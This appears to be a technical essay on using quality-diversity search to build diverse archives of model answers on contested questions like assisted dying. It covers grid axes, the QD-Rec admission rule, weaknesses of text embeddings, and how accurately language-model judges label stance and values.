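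where P(v) is the share of a speech's value appeals that goes to value v. An essay with 70% of its appeals on autonomy and 10% on each of three other values has an entropy of 0.94. If it divides its appeals equally among the four, the entropy is 1.39 and no single value stands out. A developer could set an upper limit on entropy and have the model rewrite any essay above it, instead of letting the judge pick one of four equal values.

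### Tone

A model can easily change an essay's tone without changing its argument, as in the earlier example of an essay that reached a new cell with only a new opening paragraph.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) is the closest test of how little varying the tone adds. It put 100 open-ended questions from real users to seven models. Another model then extracted the separate opinions from each answer, leaving out plain facts, hedges and self-descriptions, so differences in style counted for little. One experiment gave the models personalities, such as creative and spontaneous, or analytical and cautious. This was one of four simple ways of seeking variety, and assigning each answer an occupation in one sentence beat the best of the four by a factor of 2.5. Personality is not quite the same as tone, but the result suggests that changing tone adds few new opinions.

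Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Persona Generators* that measures based on embeddings can hide this. Coverage can hide it too. The assisted-dying grid has 12 combinations of stance and value, each in two tones. An archive with six of these combinations in both tones covers 50% of the grid, and so does one with all 12 in a single tone each, although the second contains twice as many viewpoints. Developers should therefore report coverage of the stance and value combinations separately from coverage of the full grid.

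Varying tone is still useful. If every essay for legalisation is compassionate and every essay against it is analytic, readers who prefer warm writing will appear to favour legalisation. Presenting each viewpoint in both tones separates readers' preference for a tone from their preference for a viewpoint. The most efficient way to do this may be to leave tone off the grid, search over stance and value alone, and then rewrite each of the 12 finished elites in the other tone.

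Some tones are hard to produce. In another of the single story runs, with an axis from poetic to formal, many cells near the poetic end stayed empty, and the few poetic stories the search found scored poorly. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests the search's starting examples may not have been poetic enough. The model was also small by current standards, so this would probably be less of a problem today.

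### What an empty cell means

The axes of a grid are often correlated, meaning that an answer's position on one makes some positions on another more likely. Appeals to the sanctity of life, for example, usually oppose assisted dying, so the cell for answers that support legalisation on that ground is likely to stay empty. A cell may be empty because the search failed, because few people hold the view, or because nobody does. If the search failed, the designer should make more attempts. If the view is rare, the designer should find someone who holds it. If nobody holds it, the designer should remove the cell from the grid and from the coverage figure.

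The easiest way to test whether the search missed a combination of stance, values and tone is to ask a model for it directly. If the model writes a convincing case, the search missed that combination, but this doesn't show that anyone believes the argument. Hayati and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the considerations behind each opinion it generated, and some of the frequent ones differed from those that people consider important.

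Surveys can show whether people combine the two positions. The World Values Survey asks whether euthanasia can ever be justified and how important God is in the respondent's life, so a designer can count religious respondents who accept it. Grouping respondents into broad types is less useful for this, because a view that 1% of people hold would not show up as its own type. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted people in the same survey into five types according to Schwartz's values, and the rarest type made up about 10.5% of respondents.

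A survey also can't show whether the value is the reason for the stance. The South African archbishop Desmond Tutu supported assisted dying in spite of his belief in the sanctity of life, writing in 2014 that he revered it, but not at any cost. A case for assisted dying based on that value would have to argue, for instance, that reverence for life includes letting it end well.

Collections of human arguments are better evidence on this point because they connect reasons to conclusions. The Touché data contains 9,324 arguments, each labelled with a stance and with whichever of 54 values apply, so a researcher can look up whether a combination of stance and values occurs. Most come from a collection in which paid contributors wrote one argument for and one against each proposition. The data therefore shows which combinations people can argue for, even if they don't hold those views.

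Finding no argument that combines a certain stance and value is much weaker evidence than finding one. The main collection supplies 7,368 arguments on 71 topics, or about 104 per topic. If 1% of all arguments on a topic had that combination, the chance of finding none among 104 would be 0.99 to the power 104, about 35%. It would take roughly 300 arguments to lower that chance to 5%. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also kept only arguments from this collection that at least half of the raters judged high quality, and unfamiliar positions may have failed that test more often.

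An archive can leave out positions that people hold, and it can also include some that nobody holds. Paglieri and colleagues show how to check for both problems. Their system writes descriptions of imaginary people that are meant to differ as much as possible. They had 100 of these characters answer a personality questionnaire and compared the results with answers from 1,000 real people. Ninety-eight percent of the characters fell within the range of the human answers, but together they covered only 62.9% of the human distribution. The same two measurements on an archive of opinions would show how many of its answers resemble positions that people take, and how many human positions it lacks.

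### How many cells a budget can support

Every axis multiplies the number of cells. Five stances, ten values and five tones make 250 cells, so a budget of 1,000 evaluations allows an average of four tries per cell. The first answer to reach a cell fills it, which leaves an average of three chances to improve on it. Even if every new answer were equally likely to land in any cell, 250 × (1 − 1/250)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.5 cells would stay empty on average. With correlated axes, many more would stay empty.

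Published searches on text have allowed more tries per cell. The story and opinion runs in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* had 2,000 steps, an average of 100 tries per cell with one axis (20 cells) and 20 with two axes (100 cells). The poetry runs had 200 steps for 25 cells, or eight tries each. By contrast, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated only 30 candidates per run and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. That averages at most two candidates per filled cell, which is enough for variety but leaves little competition on quality.

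More axes can reduce variety. *GAVEL* (2024), which generates new games, compressed 510 features of each game into two axes. These captured only about 28% of the variation, but a preliminary test with more axes produced a less diverse archive. For contested questions, a developer with 1,000 evaluations would do better to divide them among the 12 combinations of stance and value, about 83 each, than among 250 cells.

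A search can also add an axis partway through. In one experiment on stories, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* started with either genre or ending as the only axis and added the other after 1,000 of 2,000 steps. Across five runs of each version, the QD score on the full grid approached that of searches that used both axes from the start. The best single story also tended to be better than in those searches. Replacing one axis with the other halfway was less reliable. It helped when genre replaced ending, but made no notable difference the other way around.

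On assisted dying, a developer could therefore begin with a stance axis and add a values axis once each side has some good essays. This would be especially useful if the early essays revealed a disagreement the developer had not expected. Nobody appears to have tested adding an axis partway through a search on opinions.

### Who should choose the axes

Researchers usually choose the axes themselves. *ABench* (2026), a test of models' values, took 16 core values from official frameworks and sociological literature and divided them into 158 narrower ones. Anyone can inspect such a list before the search begins, and using the same list for several questions makes the archives comparable. But the list can easily leave out a concern that matters to people outside the institutions that wrote the source documents. Combining lists reduces dependence on any one theory. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional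 Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) uses 20 categories that merge Schwartz's values with three other lists. It also matters who applies the labels. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that the annotators of the Touché arguments all had a Western background.

It takes little work to have a model suggest axes for each question. Paglieri and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a short description of a topic, and it typically proposed two or three. These axes are specific to the topic, but a model that repeats the same few arguments may also keep overlooking the same disagreements. Hayati and colleagues compared opinions written by people and by GPT-4 on claims from an online debating forum. People's opinions in favour of a claim drew on about 10.6 distinct considerations, and GPT-4's drew on 7.9. For opinions against, the figures were 11.0 and 8.3. The gap may have narrowed with newer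 models, but it is still safer to add a model's suggestions to a list than to use them as the whole list.

Survey data comes from large and often representative samples, and it shows where people differ in practice. But the dimensions that best separate people across dozens of issues may not be the ones that divide them on a single issue such as assisted dying. Respondents can answer only the questions that researchers thought to ask. Axes can also come from embeddings, in which case nobody has to name them in advance.

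The people a decision would affect have the best claim to say which differences matter. Disabled people, for instance, might object that a cell for "protection of the vulnerable" portrays them as weak, and ask for one on equal treatment instead. No published archive of answers appears to have used axes chosen by the people affected.

The closest material is the part of the Touché data that comes from the Conference on the Future of Europe. On this online platform, anyone could make a proposal in any of 24 languages, and others could endorse or criticise it. Even for this part, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used only proposals originally written in English, identified the conclusions and premises themselves, and applied an existing list of values.

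Public involvement is slow, well-organised groups may dominate it, and it tends to produce more axes than a search can handle. For a single contested question, a sensible approach is to draw a first list from human arguments, ask affected people to correct it, and use the general taxonomies and a model's suggestions to look for gaps. If this produces 15 values and the search can handle only six, someone has to merge them, and the developer should publish the original list alongside the archive so that others can see which distinctions the merging removed.

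## Archives without axes fixed in advance

A developer often can't tell what divides people on a question until they have seen the answers. The four values in the assisted-dying grid, for instance, leave no cell for the worry that patients would stop trusting their doctors. An essay on that theme would be put in another cell, perhaps protection of the vulnerable, and be replaced by any better essay there. A grid can also have cells that stay permanently empty, which leaves a search with fewer stored solutions to build on, as *Dominated Novelty Search* notes.

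An *unstructured archive* stores answers in a list rather than in cells, and uses a measure of how far apart any two answers are. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) describes the usual rule for adding solutions. The designer sets a minimum distance, and a new solution enters if it is at least that far from every stored one. A closer solution can enter only by outscoring its neighbours, and it then replaces the weaker ones. If the minimum distance is too large, almost nothing new gets in and the search stalls, and if it is too small, poor solutions get in without having to compete.

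For text, the distance between answers usually comes from embeddings. But no single distance cutoff separates a new argument from a reworded old one, so some recent systems use embeddings only to find an answer's neighbours and then ask a judge whether the answer is new.

### How QD-Rec admits an answer

*QD-Rec*, a method from Sakana AI, works this way to recommend items from a fixed list, such as companies that Disney might buy. Each archive entry pairs an item with a *hypothesis*, which explains in two to six sentences why the item suits a particular buyer or reader. The number of possible hypotheses is unlimited, even for a finite list of items.

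At each step, a *bandit* picks an item. A bandit is a rule that favors choices that have tended to score well but still tries others, and this one adds a bonus for items unlike those already in the archive. A language model, the proposer, then writes a reason. It is given three existing entries in its prompt and may adapt one, combine several or try a new angle.

The software embeds the item and reason together and finds the three nearest entries in the archive. A judge reads all four and decides whether the new one is meaningfully different. If it is, the software adds it to the archive. If not, the judge compares it with the nearest entry and must pick a winner. The judge sees the two in random order, with no scores or indication of which is newer. The loser is removed from the archive or, if it is the new item, never added.

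A new reason therefore enters the archive even if it is weak. One archive held a proposal that JPMorgan buy Southwest Airlines, which the judge had scored 1 out of 10, partly because of limits on banks owning airlines. The proposer reused its central idea, linking travel purchases to the bank's cards and loans, to recommend buying the owner of Tripadvisor. That answer scored 5. Without any examples, the model had argued against buying Tripadvisor's owner and scored 1. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often weak entries lead to better ones. Weak entries may help a search, but a developer would have to remove them before using the archive as a response pool.

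### What the experiments found

The experiments covered four domains with two profiles each, such as two buyers or two readers. The researchers ran each set-up with five random seeds and 1,000 evaluations per run. They compared the full method with two reduced versions that share its admission rule. Novelty+Evo picks items at random instead of using the bandit, and Novelty also leaves the examples out of the prompt. Each cell below gives results for Novelty, Novelty+Evo and the full method, in that order, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the proposer. Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between entries.

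| Domain and profile | Quality | Archive size | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions, Disney | 2.40 / 2.51 / 2.91 | 85 / 135 / 214 | 0.330 / 0.353 / 0.352 |
| Acquisitions, JPMorgan | 2.88 / 2.54 / 3.04 | 95 / 108 / 183 | 0.332 / 0.363 / 0.353 |
| Papers, open-endedness researcher | 4.96 / 5.26 / 5.32 | 578 / 690 / 730 | 0.469 / 0.479 / 0.501 |
| Papers, start-up researcher | 6.21 / 6.24 / 6.24 | 658 / 737 / 789 | 0.495 / 0.502 / 0.521 |
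| Marketing, 3D printer | 6.81 / 6.73 / 7.05 | 96 / 156 / 164 | 0.219 / 0.237 / 0.243 |
| Marketing, online courses | 6.47 / 6.70 / 6.89 | 61 / 72 / 82 | 0.225 / 0.230 / 0.235 |
| Books, young-adult reader | 4.17 / 4.15 / 4.15 | 222 / 226 / 244 | 0.463 / 0.480 / 0.480 |
| Books, picture-book reader | 4.19 / 4.17 / 4.12 | 297 / 318 / 336 | 0.475 / 0.481 / 0.485 |

The gains were largest for acquisitions, although the average recommendation there still scored only about 3 out of 10. For the start-up researcher, the full method scored no higher than Novelty+Evo. With a weaker proposer, Claude Haiku 4.5, the full method scored below Novelty+Evo for the open-endedness researcher (4.87 against 5.03), and its archive was smaller than Novelty's (353 entries against 468).

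In the book domain, quality was the reader's own rating from one to five stars, and the full method brought no gain. This is weak evidence against the method, because a run tried each book at most once and got through about 90% of the young-adult reader's list, which left little room to choose better books. The ratings also measure how much the reader liked the book, and a better-written reason can't change them. The experiments therefore contain no human judgement of the reasons.

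The researchers also tested two simpler methods that use embeddings to pick relevant but dissimilar books. The books these methods picked averaged 3.31 to 3.71 stars, well below those found by any version of the search. But these methods used no ratings, while the searches could learn from up to 1,000, so the gap can't be attributed to the archive alone.

### What a run costs

At list prices, a run cost between about $13 (Novelty on books, with Haiku) and $62 (the full method on marketing, with Sonnet), or roughly 1 to 6 cents per evaluation. The cost depends on the proposer and the length of its prompt. Putting three examples in the prompt roughly triples the proposer's input, so the versions that do this cost about 1.3 times as much as Novelty. The bandit adds no cost because it runs locally. Runs on books cost the least because the star ratings replaced both the scoring judge and the duel.

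A contested question has no such ratings, so a developer would have to pay for the judge. Full essays would probably cost even more, because the proposer would write more and the judge would read four essays at every novelty check. Even at $62 each, archives for 1,000 questions would cost $62,000.

### From recommendations to contested questions

On a contested question, a stance can serve as the item and the reasons for it as the hypothesis. "Legalise assisted dying with safeguards" could then enter the archive many times, each for a different reason. The novelty check suits this well because its prompt can test whether a new answer gives a reason that its neighbours lack, without anyone listing the reasons beforehand. The scoring prompts need more change, because under those for acquisitions and marketing the judge must give a low score to any text that argues against the recommendation.

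The bandit is a poor fit for choosing among three stances. Its bonus for an item is the distance to the nearest item in the archive, which is zero for any item already there. This bonus keeps steering the search towards new items when there are 6,332 companies to choose from, but all three stances would soon be in the archive. The bonus would then be zero for each of them and the bandit would favour whichever stance the judge scores highest, so a developer would do better to take the stances in turn.

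Novelty+Evo, which adds examples to Novelty without the bandit, produced a larger archive than Novelty in all eight settings with Sonnet and in six of eight with Haiku. Adding examples had a mixed effect on quality. With Sonnet, the judge's average score rose in four settings and fell in two.

A more serious gap is that every final archive from the full method contained many items with one reason each, although the method allows many reasons for one item. Whether it can find 30 good reasons for a single stance remains untested.

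### When distance follows wording

The embedding determines which three entries the judge sees, and ordinary embeddings are poor at separating opposed positions. In *ArguAgent*, Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to group school pupils by their views with text-embedding-3-small, the model *QD-Rec* uses. That model rated "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" as highly similar. They switched to a language model, which told such claims apart more reliably.

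Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether text embeddings reflect opinion rather than wording. They took 875 statements that people had written on public issues and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. Four widely used embedding models placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

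Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting the comparison into two parts. For an original statement a, a version p that agrees with it and a version n that disagrees,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,p) - \mathrm{sim}(a,n) \;=\; \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

where Δ_S comes from the part of the embedding that reflects stance and values, and Δ_T from everything else, including wording and style. Cosine similarity gives the two equal weight. People who agree often use similar words, so both terms tend to point the same way and the weakness stays hidden. When wording and opinion conflict, Δ_T can outweigh Δ_S.

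An embedding model told to attend to stance can still retrieve many arguments for the wrong side. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed models to find arguments for or against a claim. With the strongest model, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but on another set of arguments, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. All the answers in an archive on assisted dying share a topic, but similar training might still make the model worse at distinguishing their reasons.

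These errors could do real damage under *QD-Rec*'s admission rule. Suppose a new essay supports legalisation because people should be free to die with dignity. Its nearest neighbour also mentions dignity but opposes legalisation, and its second-nearest makes the same case as the new essay. The judge correctly labels the new essay as not novel. But the duel is against the nearest entry, so if the new essay wins, it replaces the opposing essay and the archive is left with two copies of one argument. A simple fix would be to have the judge identify the entry that the new essay repeats, and hold the duel against that one.

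### Learning what counts as different

Another remedy is to learn a better distance. Blair and colleagues retrained their best embedding model on 750 synthetic examples in which wording and opinion conflict, which took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Its pass rate rose from 48% to 80%, but on real data its accuracy at predicting which of two statements a participant preferred rose only from 65.2% to 68.6%. They got better results by leaving the embedding model unchanged and using people's votes on the topic to learn a formula that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, chosen so that people end up close to statements they like. This reached 77.6% on real preferences, and about 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to beat the retrained model.

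Work on robots offers more general ways to learn a descriptor. AURORA, as Janmohamed and Cully describe it, trains a network to compress the record of a robot's behaviour into a few numbers, used as the descriptor. As the archive grows more varied, the system retrains the network, empties the archive and tries to add every solution again under its new descriptor. The method needs no human input, but the descriptor captures whatever varies most in the data, which in a set of essays might well be style.

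Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, ask people instead. A rater sees three solutions and says which of the last two is more like the first. The system then learns descriptors z that reduce

$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where D is distance and the rater has judged the second solution closer to the first than the third is. The loss reaches zero once the third is farther away by at least the margin m. The system gathers new judgements as the search finds better solutions, because the first ones concern random and often poor examples.

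On a simulated robot arm, this method reached a QD score of 72.5, against 53.0 for the best version of AURORA and 74.8 for a search given the true axes. But the "human" judgements in that test were computed from the true axes. For image generation, the feedback came from a model trained on real human judgements. In a study with 50 people, 58.4% preferred the resulting images and 31.9% preferred the best of an equally large random batch. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) develops a similar method and also tests it on simulated robots.

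Raters comparing essays would need to know what kind of similarity to judge. Without guidance, they might group two compassionate essays together even though one supports assisted dying and the other opposes it. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) describes a way to check the result. Experts arrange concepts on a flat canvas, placing similar ones close together, and researchers compare those distances with the distances in an embedding model.

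### Ranking answers by their distance from better ones

*Dominated Novelty Search* needs neither a grid nor a minimum distance. It gives each solution a score based only on the solutions that beat it:

$$\tilde f_i \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in K_i} \lVert d_i - d_j \rVert$$

Here d is a descriptor and K_i contains the k nearest solutions with higher quality than solution i. The best solution gets an infinite score because no solution has higher quality. After each round the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring solutions, so a solution can survive because it is good or because it differs from every better solution.

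Suppose k is 3 and an essay against assisted dying has a quality of 6. If its three nearest higher-quality essays are at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its score is the average, 0.6. A supporting essay with a quality of 8, whose nearest better essays are at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, scores only 0.2 and would be removed first. This is the right result, because a response pool should keep the more distinctive essay even though its quality is lower. But if the embedding placed the opposing essay just 0.1 from three better supporting ones, its score would fall to 0.1 and it would be removed first instead. No judge checks for novelty, so the method depends entirely on the distances.

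In tests with simulated robots, the method beat a MAP-Elites grid on two of three tasks and roughly matched it on the third. It also did better than the alternatives in a maze task with learned descriptors. The experiments did not include text.

### Finding the missing viewpoint

In a grid with named axes, a developer can tell from an empty cell what to look for, such as a conditional case based on autonomy. An unstructured archive has no empty cells. *QD-Rec* does report coverage by flattening the embeddings to two dimensions and laying a 25 × 25 grid over them, but the two dimensions have no names, so nobody can tell which argument belongs in an empty square.

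The diversity figure doesn't help much either. In *QD-Rec*'s runs, it changed little after the first 100 or so evaluations, although the archives kept growing, probably because later entries added new reasons within the region already covered. It also depends heavily on the embedding model. When the researchers kept the same proposer but switched the embedding model to a small Qwen model for one run per domain, the full method's diversity on the 3D-printer profile rose from 0.199 to 0.470. They conclude that diversity and coverage are comparable only within one embedding space. A developer therefore can't compare an archive's diversity with a published figure from another embedding model, or treat any fixed value as high enough.

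A partial solution is to name some axes and leave others open. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines a text embedding, reduced to two dimensions, with named features, such as sentiment and formality for creative writing. Its system reached higher coverage than *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, but it also generated text differently, so combining the two kinds of axes may not be the reason.

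For a contested question, stance is the natural axis to specify. A judge could sort the answers by stance, or a developer could follow *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which compares each text's embedding with the average embeddings of human texts for and against a proposal. Each stance would then have its own unstructured archive of reasons. An essay could no longer replace one from the other side unless one of them had been misclassified, and a stance with few entries would be easy to spot. To find missing reasons within a stance, the developer would still have to compare the archive with arguments that people have made.

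## How reliably language models judge an answer's stance and values

Sorting answers by stance stops opposing essays from displacing each other only if the judge labels their stances correctly. A grid with three named axes needs three correct labels for every answer. A mislabeled essay can displace a correctly placed one and leave the cell where it belongs empty.

### Labels, probabilities and comparisons

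The simplest way to classify an answer is to give the judge a list of defined labels and ask it to choose one. But the label alone doesn't show whether the choice was obvious or borderline.

A judge can also give a number, such as the probability of "positive" against "negative" in the opinion task of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. That task divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 bins of unequal width. Equal bins would have been a poor fit because clearly different texts can have nearly the same score. A text expressing dislike of vegetables scored 0.011 and one declaring no opinion scored 0.029, so both would fall in the lowest equal bin, which would run from 0 to 0.05. At the other end, a remark that some people prefer plant foods cooked and others raw scored 0.982, and a plain recommendation of plant-based foods scored 0.999.

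These small gaps in probability are large in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log odds rise by 2.9 from 0.982 to 0.999, compared with 2.2 from 0.5 to 0.9. Bradley and colleagues therefore made the bins narrower towards both ends, and found on reading the texts that these bins better matched people's sense of the differences. They attributed the problem to how instruction-tuned models assign probabilities to labels.

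Training on human preferences probably makes this worse, because it exaggerates majority preferences. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that models tuned this way tend to be highly confident whether or not they are right. A judge tuned this way could be almost certain of a label that many readers would dispute.

Narrower bins spread the texts out but can't correct their order. For example, one text expressed love for plant-based foods in general but dislike of beets. It scored near the middle of the scale, although both human readers called it positive.

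A judge can compare two answers instead of giving each an absolute score. Zhang and colleagues used this method in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to measure the values in models' everyday answers. They gave GPT-4o a definition of a value dimension, a model's answer and a fixed, balanced answer to the same question, and asked which answer leaned further towards, for example, secular values. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, in case the order affected its choice. If the two choices conflicted, the researchers kept the one GPT-4o had given the higher probability.

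For assisted dying, the judge could compare each essay with a balanced survey of the debate and pick the one more favourable to legalisation. This would separate essays for legalisation from essays against it, but it probably wouldn't distinguish support for legalisation only with strict safeguards from support for legalisation with none.

### How often the judge and human readers agreed

Bradley and colleagues also compared their judge's labels with human ones. Six annotators, all co-authors of the paper or their colleagues, labelled 140 texts, of which 60 were opinions on plant-based food and the rest were stories. Two annotators read each text, giving 280 annotations. Without knowing which method had produced a text, they assigned it to one of two opposed categories, such as positive and negative, or to neither. The researchers then grouped the judge's 20 bins into the same three categories,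 counting only the two middle bins as neutral.

The judge agreed with an individual annotator 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. On texts where both annotators gave the same label, the judge matched them 82% of the time, or 95% when texts that both had labeled neutral were also excluded.

More than two-thirds of the judge's errors on texts with an agreed label were therefore on neutral ones. Some of these errors may arise because the neutral band is narrow and a slightly mixed text could easily fall outside it. Even so, the 95% figure applies only to the easiest texts. A pool on assisted dying also needs conditional and undecided answers, for which the lower figures are a better guide.

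### Stance with newer models

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as judges in September 2026. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Jev, was a cheaper model built only to choose from a list of options. The judges labelled texts already known to be in favour of a target, against it or neutral. One set had 3,006 English texts, and the other had 2,584 Chinese conversations in which the judge had to label the last message.

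| Judge | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% |

The general-purpose models had to answer without reasoning first, and GPT-5.6 received up to 100 texts in one request, so they might do better with a more careful set-up. There may be little room for improvement on the English set, though. A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on that set's labels reached only 79.3%, which suggests that some of the labels are doubtful.

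For an archive, the kind of error matters as much as the total. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the Chinese conversations, but only 35 of them confused support with opposition. The other 620 involved the neutral label. Jev confused support with opposition 373 times. Jev cost 7 cents for the whole English set, against $3.90 for GPT-5.6, but a developer who chose it to save money could end up with many more essays filed under the opposite stance.

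The neutral label in this test covers texts that are off topic, purely informative, ambiguous or without a clear stance. Neither set has a label for conditional support, so the test does not measure how well a judge would recognise essays for the middle row of the assisted-dying grid.

On the Chinese set, every judge did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, fell from 78.0 with noun phrases to 70.7 with claims. "Assisted dying" is therefore probably an easier target than "This bill should become law", although the second states the disagreement more precisely.

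Essays written on request usually state their position, but some useful answers will only imply theirs. For example, a story about a hospital visit can make a case against assisted dying without mentioning the law. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scores texts from 0 to 1 by how much a reader has to infer, taking account of irony, missing background and whether the text names its target. On 1,249 English tweets, GPT-4o-mini labelled the stance correctly for 86% of those scoring between 0.1 and 0.2, but only 42% of those between 0.4 and 0.5 and about 38% of those above 0.7.

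The model labeled too many fairly direct tweets as opposed. It labeled 75% of the most indirect tweets "none", although many of them did take a side. GPT-4o was more accurate overall but answered "none" on indirect tweets even more often. Both models are old, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date, but the same difficulty in telling a hidden stance from no stance may explain some of GPT-5.6's errors.

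Better prompting did little to solve this. Niu and Zhang tried 15 methods on the hardest tweets, including step-by-step reasoning, retrieved examples and debates between models. Prompts that encouraged inference produced more false stances, and urging caution led to more "none" answers. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) found that giving the judge background on the topic from Wikipedia or a web search tends to make stance labels worse.

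### Recognising values

Values are harder to label than stances because there are more of them and they overlap. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model ranked the three values that best fitted each text. The first choice was correct 68% of the time on average, and 86% of the time for the best model, Gemma-4-26B. The correct value was among the three 89% of the time.

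Ordinary essays would probably be harder to judge than these test texts. The reference labels came from two other models, which agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled. From that third, the researchers chose the highest-scoring texts for each value.

In about half of the errors, the models chose a value next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected by chance. Some confusions ran mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people, as benevolence, which concerns people close to us, but made the reverse error only 2.9% of the time. On assisted dying, a judge with this bias could mistake a demand for equal protection of disabled people for a plea to be kind to individual patients, and so underestimate how common the argument from equality is.

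Changing the language seems to cause fewer problems, at least for short answers. Zhang and colleagues had professionals translate the same hand-picked answers from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Across the five languages, their judge's accuracy stayed between 80% and 84% for traditional against secular values, and between 88% and 91% for security against self-expression. The weaker models' much lower scores on the Chinese set in the stance test may therefore be due more to the conversations than to the language.

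The researchers had chosen those answers because they were clearly distinct. They also tested a modified judge on 120 pairs of ordinary model answers that they labelled by hand, and it scored 85.8% on the first dimension and 78.3% on the second. This judge could declare a tie, and it earned half a point for confusing a tie with a preference, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. With only 120 pairs, the 78.3% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

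### Mentioning a value and endorsing it

A judge can identify a value correctly and still misread the writer's attitude to it. The annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) give the example "I never went to church", which expresses the value of tradition while going against it. Annotators therefore label the attitude separately. The prompt in *Beyond Independent Labels* counts a value as present whether the text supports or opposes it. A judge using that prompt could put an essay in an autonomy cell because it keeps mentioning autonomy, even if the essay argues that protecting frail patients matters more.

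Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, split the task in two. One model finds which of Schwartz's values a text discusses, and another then decides whether the text encourages each value, discourages it or stays neutral. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Two people reached a kappa of 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 once attitudes were included. The judge's kappa with people was about 0.62 on 240 examples. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.62 means 81% agreement, and 0.81 means about 90%. The two-step judge was therefore useful, but it agreed with people clearly less often than people agreed with each other.

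A scale can record how strongly a text supports a value. The judge prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) has a five-step scale from strong opposition to strong support, and includes an instruction to look beyond stock phrases such as "I value". *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one scale for how closely a response resembles someone who holds the value and another for whether it defends or criticises that value. Scores from two model judges and three students correlated at 0.74 to 0.80. But a high correlation shows only that the scores rise and fall together, so a judge that rated every essay one step too high could correlate perfectly with people and still put many essays in the wrong cell.

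None of this shows how to identify which value an essay emphasises when it endorses several. Nair and Wang had asked for the preferred arguments first, so they could rank values by the order of the arguments, but an ordinary essay may save its strongest argument for the end. For a response pool, a prompt could instead ask the judge to identify the reason the conclusion depends on most, though a developer would first have to test that prompt against human labels.

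### How errors add up across a grid

Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time on stance, 80% on values and 90% on tone. If the errors are independent, the share of answers in the correct cell is

$$0.85 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.612$$

or about 61%. The errors may not be independent. If the same confusing essays cause most of the mistakes, the share could be as high as 80%. If no essay is ever wrong on more than one axis, it falls to 55%.

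Labelling errors are a worse problem for rare cells. Suppose 2% of candidates belong in a certain cell, and the judge recognises 80% of those but wrongly files 5% of all other candidates there. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 belong in the cell and 16 of them reach it. Of the other 980, 49 are placed there by mistake. Only 16 of the 65 candidates placed in the cell, about 25%, belong there. The cell keeps only one candidate, its elite. If quality is unrelated to whether the label was right, there is about a 75% chance that the elite is in the wrong cell.

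The 5% rate is higher than an even spread of errors would give. If the 39% of answers misplaced in the first example were spread evenly over the 23 wrong cells, each cell would receive less than 2% of the answers that belong elsewhere. Even then, with 61% of its own answers recognised, the rare cell would receive about 29 answers, of which fewer than half (12) belonged there. But errors are unlikely to spread evenly, since models tend to confuse neighbouring values, so a rare cell next to a crowded one could well receive 5%. Naming the rare cell when asking the model for answers should help, because more of the candidates would then belong there.

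### When readers disagree about the label

All these accuracy figures depend on each answer having a correct label. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, notes that annotators may disagree on the stance of ambiguous texts, which makes a correct label hard to establish. In the Russian test, two trained annotators chose the same one of ten values only 62% of the time. Gemma's higher figure of 86% doesn't show that it judges values better than the annotators, because it measures how often Gemma matched labels that two other models had agreed on. Individual annotators matched those labels 78% of the time.

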